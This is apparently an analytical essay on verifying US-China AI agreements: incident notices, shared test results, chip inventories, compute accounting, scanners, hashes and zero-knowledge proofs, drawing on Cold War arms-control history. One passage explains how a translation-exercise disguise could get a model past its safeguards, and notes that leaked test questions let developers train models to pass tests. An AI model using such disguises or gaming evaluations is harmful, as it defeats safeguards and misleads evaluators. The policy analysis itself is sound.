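A notice of this kind can keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two countries also agreed at the September summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. That channel could easily overlap with the one for AI notices. But if a Chinese AI agent breaks into an American power company and Beijing calls it an accident, Washington has only Beijing's word that nobody ordered it. The notice would still let the company search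 its own logs for the intrusion, perhaps weeks before it would otherwise have noticed anything.

The United States would probably learn more than China from honest notices, because American incidents tend to come out anyway. Suppose each country has five serious incidents a year, and that without notices China would hear about four of the American ones and the United States about only one of the Chinese ones. With full reporting, the United States would hear about four more and China about one more. Even if Beijing kept quiet about three of its four hidden incidents, the United States would still learn as much as China.

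A notice also shows what a model can do. If a company admits that an unreleased model got through a bank's defenses, its rival learns that the model exists and roughly how good it is at hacking. This probably hurts the leader more than the follower, which is why the American advantage here is small.

### Shared test results

A government that receives a rival's test results has to know that the testers examined the right model and that the tests measure what they are supposed to. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that secure hardware might eventually show that the model under test is the one the developer trained or released. They were less hopeful about confirming that the tests measure the right things, because the science of testing models was still at an early stage.

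Missile inspectors had an easier job than AI inspectors would. Under the INF Treaty, they had to tell the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked the same from outside. They did this by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that AI has no comparable instrument with readings that trained experts on both sides could check against an objective standard.

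China would probably learn more from an exchange about released models, because Americans can already test the open Chinese models themselves. Results for unreleased models would be new to both governments and would show them how far Chinese laboratories were behind American ones.

Detailed results can also help someone misuse a model. Suppose testers report that a model refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests but answered two that they had disguised as translation exercises. Anyone with access to both the report and the model can use the same disguise to get past the model's safeguards until its developer fixes them. The test questions are sensitive too, because a developer who has them can train a model to pass the test.

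### Declared training runs

Outsiders already know part of what a declaration would reveal. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading AI developers, including OpenAI, devote to research, training and inference (running finished models). A declaration would add the dates and sizes of particular runs.

Both countries could accept the same threshold and still declare very different numbers of runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. A high threshold would therefore cover mostly American runs.

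Suppose the treaty's reporting threshold covers 12 American training runs and three Chinese ones in a year. Without the treaty, Beijing would have found out about eight of the American runs, and Washington about one of the Chinese runs. China then learns of four new runs and the United States of two, although Washington began by knowing a smaller share. Now suppose a lower threshold covers 20 American and 12 Chinese runs, of which Beijing would have known about 14 and Washington about four. China then learns of six new runs and the United States of eight. Negotiators could change who gains more by moving the threshold, so they would probably argue over it.

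China may also value each declaration more, since early warning is worth most to a follower.

Still, a declaration covers a training run, while the danger comes from what the model can do. Daley notes that reasoning models can gain new abilities when they spend more compute on each answer, without a new training run to declare. With better training methods, a run below the threshold can also produce the kind of model the threshold was meant to cover. The declarations would need frequent revision to remain useful.

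### Counting chips

The United States would probably learn most from a chip inventory, because outsiders know so little about how many chips China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total between 558,000 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a fivefold range. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

Smuggling accounts for part of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the compute in the country.

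Chip ownership is much clearer outside China. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, without a breakdown by company.

Public information about American data center locations is less complete, but the sites aren't hard to find. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, researchers at Epoch AI searched satellite images of the county and soon recognized the buildings from their familiar design. Epoch AI's project covered only large, visible sites, and had identified those that house 15 percent of frontier chips worldwide. An American inventory would reveal many of the remaining sites and would be useful to a saboteur.

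The United States can also find large Chinese sites without Beijing's help. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements to estimate that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, draws 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion. American intelligence agencies presumably know more than a research group, so they might learn less from an inventory than the public estimates suggest.

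For China, the most awkward disclosure would be where its chips came from. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records to show that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, in about half a year. An inventory that listed serial numbers would let American investigators do the same for hundreds of thousands of chips and trace them to their sellers. Beijing therefore has good reason to refuse such an inventory, even if it would agree to disclose the total number of chips.

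Counting chips requires no new technology. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as usable now, though it requires many people and does not provide continuous monitoring.

The difficulty is undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably pick out a data center above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, because its cooling towers or large chillers are unusual for a building of its size. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like what a hospital or supermarket has on its roof. At a hundredth, everything fits in a 12-meter container. They think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if a government were actively hiding it.

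The 10-megawatt figure comes from one test of an image-recognition program, which recognized every site in the sample above that size and missed the four below it. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

### Why data centers are visible but risky to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe compared weapons on two properties that help explain why finding a site is easier than inspecting it. What they call distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it.

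Nuclear power plants have one of these problems. In 1967 an American official wrote that other countries could often locate a nuclear facility on their own, but that what happened inside was "usually impossible to determine without inspection". States accepted inspectors anyway, because nuclear technology has few uses and the plants are separate from other facilities. West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but did not mention any risk to military forces. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

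Like a nuclear plant, a data center is large enough for a satellite to find, and it uses a great deal of power. But a rack of chips looks the same whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to plan air strikes, so an inspector has to examine what the chips are computing. The same chips may also serve banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies. Unlike a reactor inspector, who learns about reactors, a data center inspector could learn something about any of the center's users.

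Vaynman and Volpe's history of weapons in space suggests that this problem will get worse. In the 1960s, military and scientific satellites were easy to tell apart and had few uses. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 could therefore ban nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections, because American officials trusted their own intelligence.

During the 1970s satellites became more versatile, and armies and businesses came to depend on them. When the superpowers tried to ban anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, because its ability to repair satellites meant it could also wreck them. The Americans said they would never use it that way, but could not find a safe way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures needed for inspection could create "an unacceptable risk".

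AI seems to be moving in the same direction. A data center that only trains one company's models is still fairly easy to inspect. Each new customer who runs something important there gives the host another reason to keep inspectors out.

### Records of chip use

Records of chip use would show what a developer did, while a chip count shows only what it could do. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data center registers how its chips have been used and then shows that too few hours remain for a forbidden training run.

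A data center with 10,000 chips, for example, has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million to train its V3 model. If the operator can account for 7 million hours, the remaining 200,000 are far too few to train another V3 on similar chips. But 14 such data centers would together have 2.8 million unexplained hours, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. The accounts therefore have to cover the whole country, including fairly small data centers.

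Someone must also check that the register is accurate. One way is to repeat a sample of the work in a data center that both sides trust, but such a center would be hard to build. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers analog sensors on the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a cluster and the outside world as raw evidence for later checks.

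Scher and Thiergart warn that most of the tools they examined would take years to develop. They add that more physical access can often replace missing technology, but it would also expose more of what the host wants to hide.

Daley's main concern is what a rival could work out from the records themselves, even in summary form. A series of totals could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. If a cluster is 20 percent busy for a month, 90 percent busy for the next eight weeks, and then 20 percent busy again, a rival can guess that a major training run has just ended. If the rival saw the same pattern before two earlier releases, it can also guess when the next model will come out.

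Gaps in the records are informative too, because chips that keep dropping out suggest problems with power, cooling or spare parts. Daley thinks analysts could combine such records with satellite images, electricity use, job advertisements, publications and shipments of parts to estimate how quickly a country could mobilize its chips in an emergency. A state also has to consider what better AI systems might extract from the same records in five years.

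Neither country publishes such records, so both governments would learn a lot. The Chinese would learn how the American laboratories they are trying to catch pace their work, and the Americans would learn where export controls hurt China most. It's hard to say which information is worth more, and the answer could change whenever Washington tightened or relaxed the controls.

### Access to laboratories and models

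The most intrusive proposals come from researchers who want to halt the development of superintelligence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether anyone is doing forbidden research. They include interviews with researchers, regular statements signed by at least five employees from different divisions, and full-time auditors inside AI companies. Full-time auditors have a precedent in the United States, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

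Inspectors would have to be that close because much AI research leaves almost no physical trace. Scher cites a finding that developers needed the computing power of fewer than eight H100s to work out about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nobody could find a cluster that small from space. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers eventually need a bigger run to test an idea, and bigger runs are easier to detect.

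China would probably gain more from this kind of access, because it starts out knowing less about how the best American models work, and what it doesn't know is probably worth more. Access to a model's weights would be especially risky, because a visitor who copied them would have the whole model. Chinese laboratories also have training data, failed experiments and unreleased models that would interest American visitors.

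*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would each run their own verification effort alongside an international agency. The agency would have to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. Such a clause may keep auditors from publishing a training method, but they would still remember it.

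Past treaties also suggest that states will accept the less intrusive measures first. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, using their own weights. The INF Treaty scored about 54, Open Skies 36 and the ban on biological weapons 19. The researchers think reporting duties and agreed triggers for action could carry over to AI, but that deep access to systems and training data will be much harder to justify.

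They also found political conditions explained the unusual scores better than the weapon's danger did. If they are right, Washington and Beijing might accept deeper access than the technology alone would suggest, provided each wanted it from the other about equally.

### What evidence would settle the balance

The greatest uncertainty in these estimates is what each government already knows, which neither will publish. Researchers could measure how accurate public estimates are by applying ChinaTalk's method to American companies whose chip purchases are better documented. If the method is usually off by half, the range for China is probably about as wide as it should be, but if it is usually close, Washington has less to learn from an inventory than the range suggests.

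Governments could test their own knowledge more directly by having analysts write down their best estimates of what the other side will declare before an exchange, then comparing them with the declarations. If American analysts expected 1.4 million chips and China declared 1.5 million, either the analysts learned very little from the inventory or China declared what it thought they would believe, and inspectors would have to find out which.

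Koopmanschap and Barten's study can't fill this gap, because they did not model how the United States and China would check each other.

Daley proposes that, before negotiators settle their positions, government agencies, laboratories and chip makers test monitoring systems together to learn what information compliance records leak. The model is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing ideas used in the nuclear test ban's verification system. A similar group for AI would have to work much faster.

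One useful trial would need only a company willing to lend its compliance records. Two teams of analysts would predict the size and release date of the company's next model, one using only public information and the other also using six months of those records. If the second team did much better, that would show that the records reveal the company's schedule.

The value of a secret is harder to measure than the amount a rival learns. American engineers could partly measure the value of DeepSeek's published methods by estimating how many weeks of work each one saved them. Chinese engineers cannot make that estimate for American methods they have never seen.

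## Whether the terms can make an unequal exchange fair

An exchange that would favor one side might still be acceptable to both on different terms. Negotiators could change the order of disclosure, ask more of one side or compensate the other for the difference, limit what inspectors can see, or have a joint or neutral body hold the data.

### Which facts come first

The usual advice, which the CIA gave in 1951, is to exchange harmless facts first and sensitive ones later. But rivals often disagree about which facts are harmless. American companies report their spending on data centers, so Washington would give up fairly little by exchanging chip inventories early, while Beijing might expose its smuggling routes. Washington would give up more than Beijing by exchanging the designs of leading models, because several Chinese companies publish theirs and the leading American companies keep theirs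 secret.

The order matters because either side can leave partway through. Suppose, using invented values, that the United States gains 6 and China loses 3 from exchanging chip inventories, while the United States loses 2 and China gains 7 from exchanging training methods. Each country gains 4 overall if they do both. But if they exchange inventories first, the United States does better to leave afterwards with 6, and if they exchange methods first, China does better to leave with 7. Each country therefore wants the exchange that benefits it to come first, and has good reason to refuse the opposite order.

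The two countries could cut both exchanges into ten parts and do one part of each at the same time. Every round would then be worth 0.4 to each country, and neither would gain by leaving early. This might work for inventories, which they could exchange one region at a time. It is much harder for training methods, because an engineer who has seen half of a method may be able to guess the rest.

A state can also ask for something other than information in return at each stage, as the Soviets did in 1959 when they tied inspection to disarmament. China could similarly ask Washington to relax some chip controls when it hands over its inventory.

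### Asking more of one side, or paying it

In the map case, A reveals 10 new sites and B reveals 80. The treaty could make the numbers equal by letting B list only 30 sites, 20 that A already knows and 10 that it doesn't. That would be fair by one measure, but A couldn't use the list to verify anything, since it would leave out 70 of B's sites. A has only 10 secret sites to reveal, so if B is to get something for the other 70, A has to offer something other than site locations.

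Unequal inspection quotas have a better justification. During the Cold War, the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that the Soviets could check American compliance just by following the press, public debate and congressional hearings, while the United States had no similar way to check theirs. Heritage wanted stricter checks on the Soviets, but the same observation could justify unequal quotas, such as 20 inspections a year in the secretive state and five in the open one. This might leave the two states equally confident about each other.

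States rarely accept an unequal exchange openly. In December 2018 Russia refused to let the United States inspect a cruise missile that Washington said broke the INF Treaty. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018), Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said inspections had to take place in both countries. Some analysts had suggested pairing a visit to the missile with one to the American launchers in Romania that Russia had complained about.

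Pride is probably part of the reason, since a great power that accepts more inspectors than its rival seems to admit it is less trustworthy. Equal numbers are also easier to defend at home, because a senator can understand 20 visits each. A government that accepts 20 visits in return for five has to explain why it didn't accept only 15.

Setting the price is also difficult in practice. To claim payment for revealing 80 secret sites, B first has to say that it has about 80, which is part of the information it wanted to sell. If B withholds the number, A can't tell whether the price is reasonable.

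Formal equality also restrains the side making the demands. In the INF talks, the Americans would have had little reason to drop their demand for inspections at any time and place if only the Soviets had been subject to them.

One compromise is to apply the same formula to both states, even if it gives them different numbers of visits. Applied to the INF figures, a rule of one short-notice visit a year for every seven declared facilities would have sent about 19 American teams to Soviet sites and four Soviet teams to American ones. But the formula adjusts only for the number of sites, so a small secretive state would still receive few visits.

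BASIC (2024), a London think tank that works on nuclear disarmament, expects future arms control between the major powers to be asymmetric and to cover different types of weapons. That would make compensation easier to disguise, because when two states give up different things, it is hard to show that one has given up more.

For AI, the most obvious compensation would be access to chips. Suppose the United States agreed to sell China 100,000 advanced chips a year for five years in return for a complete inventory. China would reveal everything in the first year, and a new American administration could stop the sales in the second. China could protect itself by releasing the inventory in five parts as the chips arrived. Washington can't take back delivered chips, so they are more reliable compensation than a promise of goodwill. But they would also help Chinese laboratories catch up, so the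 United States would give up some of its lead in exchange for transparency.

### A scanner that measured one part of a missile

A third way to make inspection fairer is to let the inspector learn only what is needed to verify the treaty. The best-known attempt was at the Votkinsk missile plant, which had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the permitted SS-25. The missiles' first stages were identical, so an American inspector who saw a long canister on a railcar couldn't be sure which missile it held. Opening every canister would have shown the Americans far more about the SS-25 than they needed to know.

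The second stages had different dimensions. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, worked on ways to monitor factory gates and built a full-scale demonstration site. This work led to CargoScan, a large X-ray machine for Votkinsk. A cable pulled the railcar through the machine, which measured the second stage's length and diameter. Those measurements were enough to identify the missile. CargoScan was separate from the inspectors' neutron detector.

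American experts had to explain the technology to Soviet experts, who had not developed it. In December 1989 the two governments signed a memorandum with detailed rules for using the scanner, and Americans finished installing it the next month. According to an official history reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials then raised concerns about how the Americans would store the magnetic tapes, how the two sides would operate the machine together and whether the X-rays were safe. Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, writes in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that the Soviets also worried about what design details the scanner might reveal.

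On 1 March 1990 a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The Americans asked to scan it, and the Soviets refused because they had not agreed that the scanner was ready. The two sides moved the railcar into a building in the American compound and watched it together for eight days. On 9 March the Soviets opened the canister, and the inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and counted three stages, one more than the SS-20 had. The railcar then left without a scan, as did two others that day.

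Secretary of State James Baker protested to Shevardnadze. Experts from Washington and Moscow spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without making the scanner less useful. By the end of the month, the scanner was being used on missiles. Lifflander recalls that Washington classed the episode as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation.

The Soviets let Americans look at the missile with flashlights but would not let them X-ray it. One likely reason is that an X-ray shows the inside. Another is that a tape keeps an exact image that specialists can study for years, while an inspector remembers only roughly what the missile looked like. The Soviets' question about tape storage was therefore reasonable.

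According to Coe and Vaynman, the Soviets later also complained that the scanner was collecting images several centimeters larger than the rules allowed. The extra centimeters would not have affected whether the missile was identified as an SS-20, but they might have shown part of it that the Americans had no right to see. The Soviets could raise this minor dispute because they knew what the scanner was supposed to record and could check what it did record.

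Daley would require this kind of checking for AI monitoring, because security should not depend on trusting the inspector. The inspected side should be able to confirm what an inspector collected, kept and passed on, which Daley calls "filterability". Daley also wants limits on how long anyone keeps the data, and tests of what a rival could learn by combining the answers to many harmless questions.

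### Checking chips without seeing their work

AI has no equivalent of a missile's second stage that inspectors could measure. Researchers who study the inner workings of models might eventually find a sign of danger that both sides accept, but Fujimoto and Benz do not think the current methods are mature enough to convince experts everywhere. Most proposals therefore rely on checking how a developer used its chips or how a model performed on a test.

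Many of them rely on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one letter in the file changes the hash, and in practice nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. A developer can therefore give an inspector a record's hash today while keeping the record private. If the inspector asks to check the record next year, the inspector can detect a doctored version because its hash won't match.

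*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* applies this to a whole data center. Devices on every cable to the outside world would hash all the traffic, and the inspector would receive only the hashes. The inspector would later choose some hashes at random, and the operator would have to put the matching data into a sealed computing center. That center would repeat the work and check that it followed the rules, without showing the inspector the data.

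The inspected side could also watch the inspector. A passive splitter on the optical fiber would give the operator a copy of everything the device sent out, and the operator could then recalculate every hash and check that the device had sent nothing else. Because either side could hide a message in spare fields in the traffic, the device would also rewrite those fields using random numbers that neither side could choose alone. This meets much of Daley's requirement, at least on paper. The designers have not built the device, though they think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months.

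Random checks can catch even rare false records. If an operator misreports 0.1 percent of its records, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. Larger violations take far fewer checks to find. A training run the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take up about 39 percent of a month's work at a 10,000-chip data center. If the records cover chip time evenly and the operator misreports the run, ten checks would have a 99 percent chance of finding a false record. If the operator spread the run over 14 such centers, about 2.8 percent of the records would be false, and 100 checks in total would have a 94 percent chance of finding one.

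So sampling is unlikely to be the weak point. These figures hold only if whoever replays a false record can tell that it is false, which is hard because AI computations don't always produce the same output twice. The device also monitors only traffic that passes through its cables. It would make it difficult to get the results of a secret training run out of the building unnoticed, but it would not stop the run itself. It would also do nothing about a data center the operator never declared.

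Zero-knowledge proofs might avoid the need for a sealed center. They let someone prove a statement about secret data without showing the data. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, built a prototype that proves how well a model does on a test. The developer first commits to the model's weights, much as it would with a hash. The auditor then chooses the test questions, so the developer can't train the model to pass them. The developer runs the test and supplies a proof that the score came from the committed model.

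The prototype took 41 to 59 seconds to prove the main operations for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The auditor could check the proof in under half a second. These are good results, but DeepSeek's V3 is about 50 times the size of the 13-billion-parameter model, and the times cover only the operations the researchers measured.

More importantly, the method only proves facts about a finished model, so it can't show how the developer trained it, including whether a run stayed below a compute limit. Proving the training itself is far slower. An earlier method took about 15 minutes for each step of training a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

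The prototype also assumes that the auditor knows the model's architecture, which leading American companies keep secret. It assumes that the auditor will follow the rules while trying to learn what it can, but a rival government might break them. The proof also doesn't show that the committed model is the developer's best one, so a laboratory could submit last year's model and hide this year's. Even a perfect proof reveals the score, which the laboratory may not want its rival to know.

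### How far the tools are from a treaty

Simpler tools already work between organizations that roughly trust each other. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which all sides could inspect the code before it ran on their private data. It used confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that keeps data hidden while the chip processes it. Harack thinks this protection is probably good enough for commercial models. But the feature's designers were not trying to keep out great powers, and Harack would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

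Engineers have begun to test systems meant for harder cases. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips that repeats recorded work to check it. The startup Lucid Computing is running a testbed in which a government-funded team attacks the equipment and publishes its findings, including failures.

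Amodo is also working on memory wipes, which would show that a cluster isn't storing a forbidden model. The inspector sends enough random numbers to fill the memory and then asks for them back. If the operator can return them all, there was no room for anything else. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* sets a goal of completing a wipe in minutes rather than hours. A first test reportedly took about a day for one rack and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, enough to hold many large models.

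Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that the algorithms have progressed well, but almost everything needed to turn them into a working system has not. Amodo's progress tracker lists the security of the computers that repeat the work, the installation of the cable taps, and physical security as "not on track". Nobody has yet seriously attacked the method of repeating the work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judged that checks on data centers could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort, but most of that effort has yet to happen.

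The most demanding design is in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Cankaya, who also worked on the cable device, assumes that each government is conspiring with all its companies and has the best hackers in the world. Each side would calculate the hashes on its own equipment and compare the results, so neither would have to trust a chip the other had made. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

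An attacker could still buy the same equipment and practice on it in secret until an attack worked. A mismatched hash is also ambiguous, since it could result from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray flipping a bit. If the inspector excuses every mismatch, an operator can pass off cheating as a malfunction, but the agreement won't last long if every mismatch is treated as cheating. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on a series of increasingly thorough investigations. The later ones would presumably reveal more, so an honest operator with faulty equipment could end up losing secrets.

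These tools would help most where one side has valuable technical secrets at a site the other wants to inspect. In AI, the side with such secrets is more often the United States, although China would benefit from any method that proved how many chips it has in total without identifying who sold them.

### Who holds the data

The two sides could also give the data to a body that neither controls. Daley proposes a jointly governed secretariat that would receive narrow records of chip use, compare them with inventories and ask for a visit if something looked wrong. Harack suggests running the checks on secret data in a neutral data center that both sides oversee. The inspector could also keep its test questions secret there, which matters when a test of whether a model understands biological weapons contains information on how to make them.

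In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) found that international bodies do a disproportionate share of inspections between adversaries, which they take as a sign that an inspector's credibility matters. But they recommend bilateral oversight for the near term. The closest precedent for Washington and Beijing is the United States and the Soviet Union. Their treaties set up no independent organization to collect data, according to UNIDIR (2019), a United Nations research institute. Each government gathered its own evidence and decided for itself whether the other had complied.

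A neutral body would help a country with few satellites or analysts more than a superpower with plenty of both. But its staff might not be neutral. Khrushchev didn't believe anyone could be neutral between the two blocs, and the CIA's penetration of the inspection teams in Iraq showed that an international staff can include spies. If 200 employees have access to the body's records and each has a 1 percent chance of secretly working for a government, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. With 20 such employees it is 18 percent, which is still worrying if the records contain a training method worth billions of dollars.

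Cankaya's answer is to build inspection teams from people of different backgrounds who watch one another. A body could also divide the key to its records so that reading them required both an American and a Chinese employee. That would protect against a single spy, but it would also let an accused government block an investigation by telling its employee not to cooperate, much as a Soviet administrator could have blocked one under the troika.

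Proposals for joint control over training have the same weakness. Under some of them, a large run could start only after every party had approved it with an electronic signature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has built a prototype and that it isn't clear what should happen when one party doesn't answer. If the run had to wait, a rival would be tempted not to answer.

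It is probably safest for the body to hold very little. If it keeps only hashes and the inspected country keeps the records, a corrupt employee has almost nothing to sell. The country could destroy an incriminating record, but it would then be unable to produce it when challenged, and the treaty could count that as a violation.

### Secrets that are not technical

Better terms help less when a government mainly fears that outsiders will see how it runs the country. Akhromeev wanted to hide the state of Soviet divisions, so a scanner that measured only missiles would not have reassured him if inspectors still walked past broken tanks. Saddam's officials worried about visits to the palaces and the security office. They would have worried just as much if access had expanded in small steps, or if the inspectors had worked for a neutral body or carried very precise instruments.

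Suppose a Chinese province has told Beijing that it runs 50,000 advanced chips, but 30,000 of them are sitting idle or don't exist. If the treaty requires a count, it would reveal the shortfall even if encryption hid what the other 20,000 were computing. Negotiators could ask for less, such as proof that the province has no more than 60,000 chips, so that the paperwork wouldn't reveal anything embarrassing. But an inspector would still have to visit the building to check that the equipment was genuine, and would see the empty racks.

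The most private designs depend heavily on such visits. Cankaya's system would continuously record who entered a data center and which devices they touched, while foreign sensors monitored for unusual radio signals and sounds. It would protect a laboratory's training methods, perhaps very well, but it would put a foreign power's equipment in some of the country's most sensitive buildings. Soviet leaders had much the same objection to outside authority on their soil. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that sovereignty concerns may stop an AI agreement before technical limits do.

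The United States also has internal affairs to protect. An American president might not want Chinese inspectors to learn which intelligence agency rents space in a commercial data center, or that a company had ignored the government's safety rules, though an American reporter may well publish the safety violation anyway.
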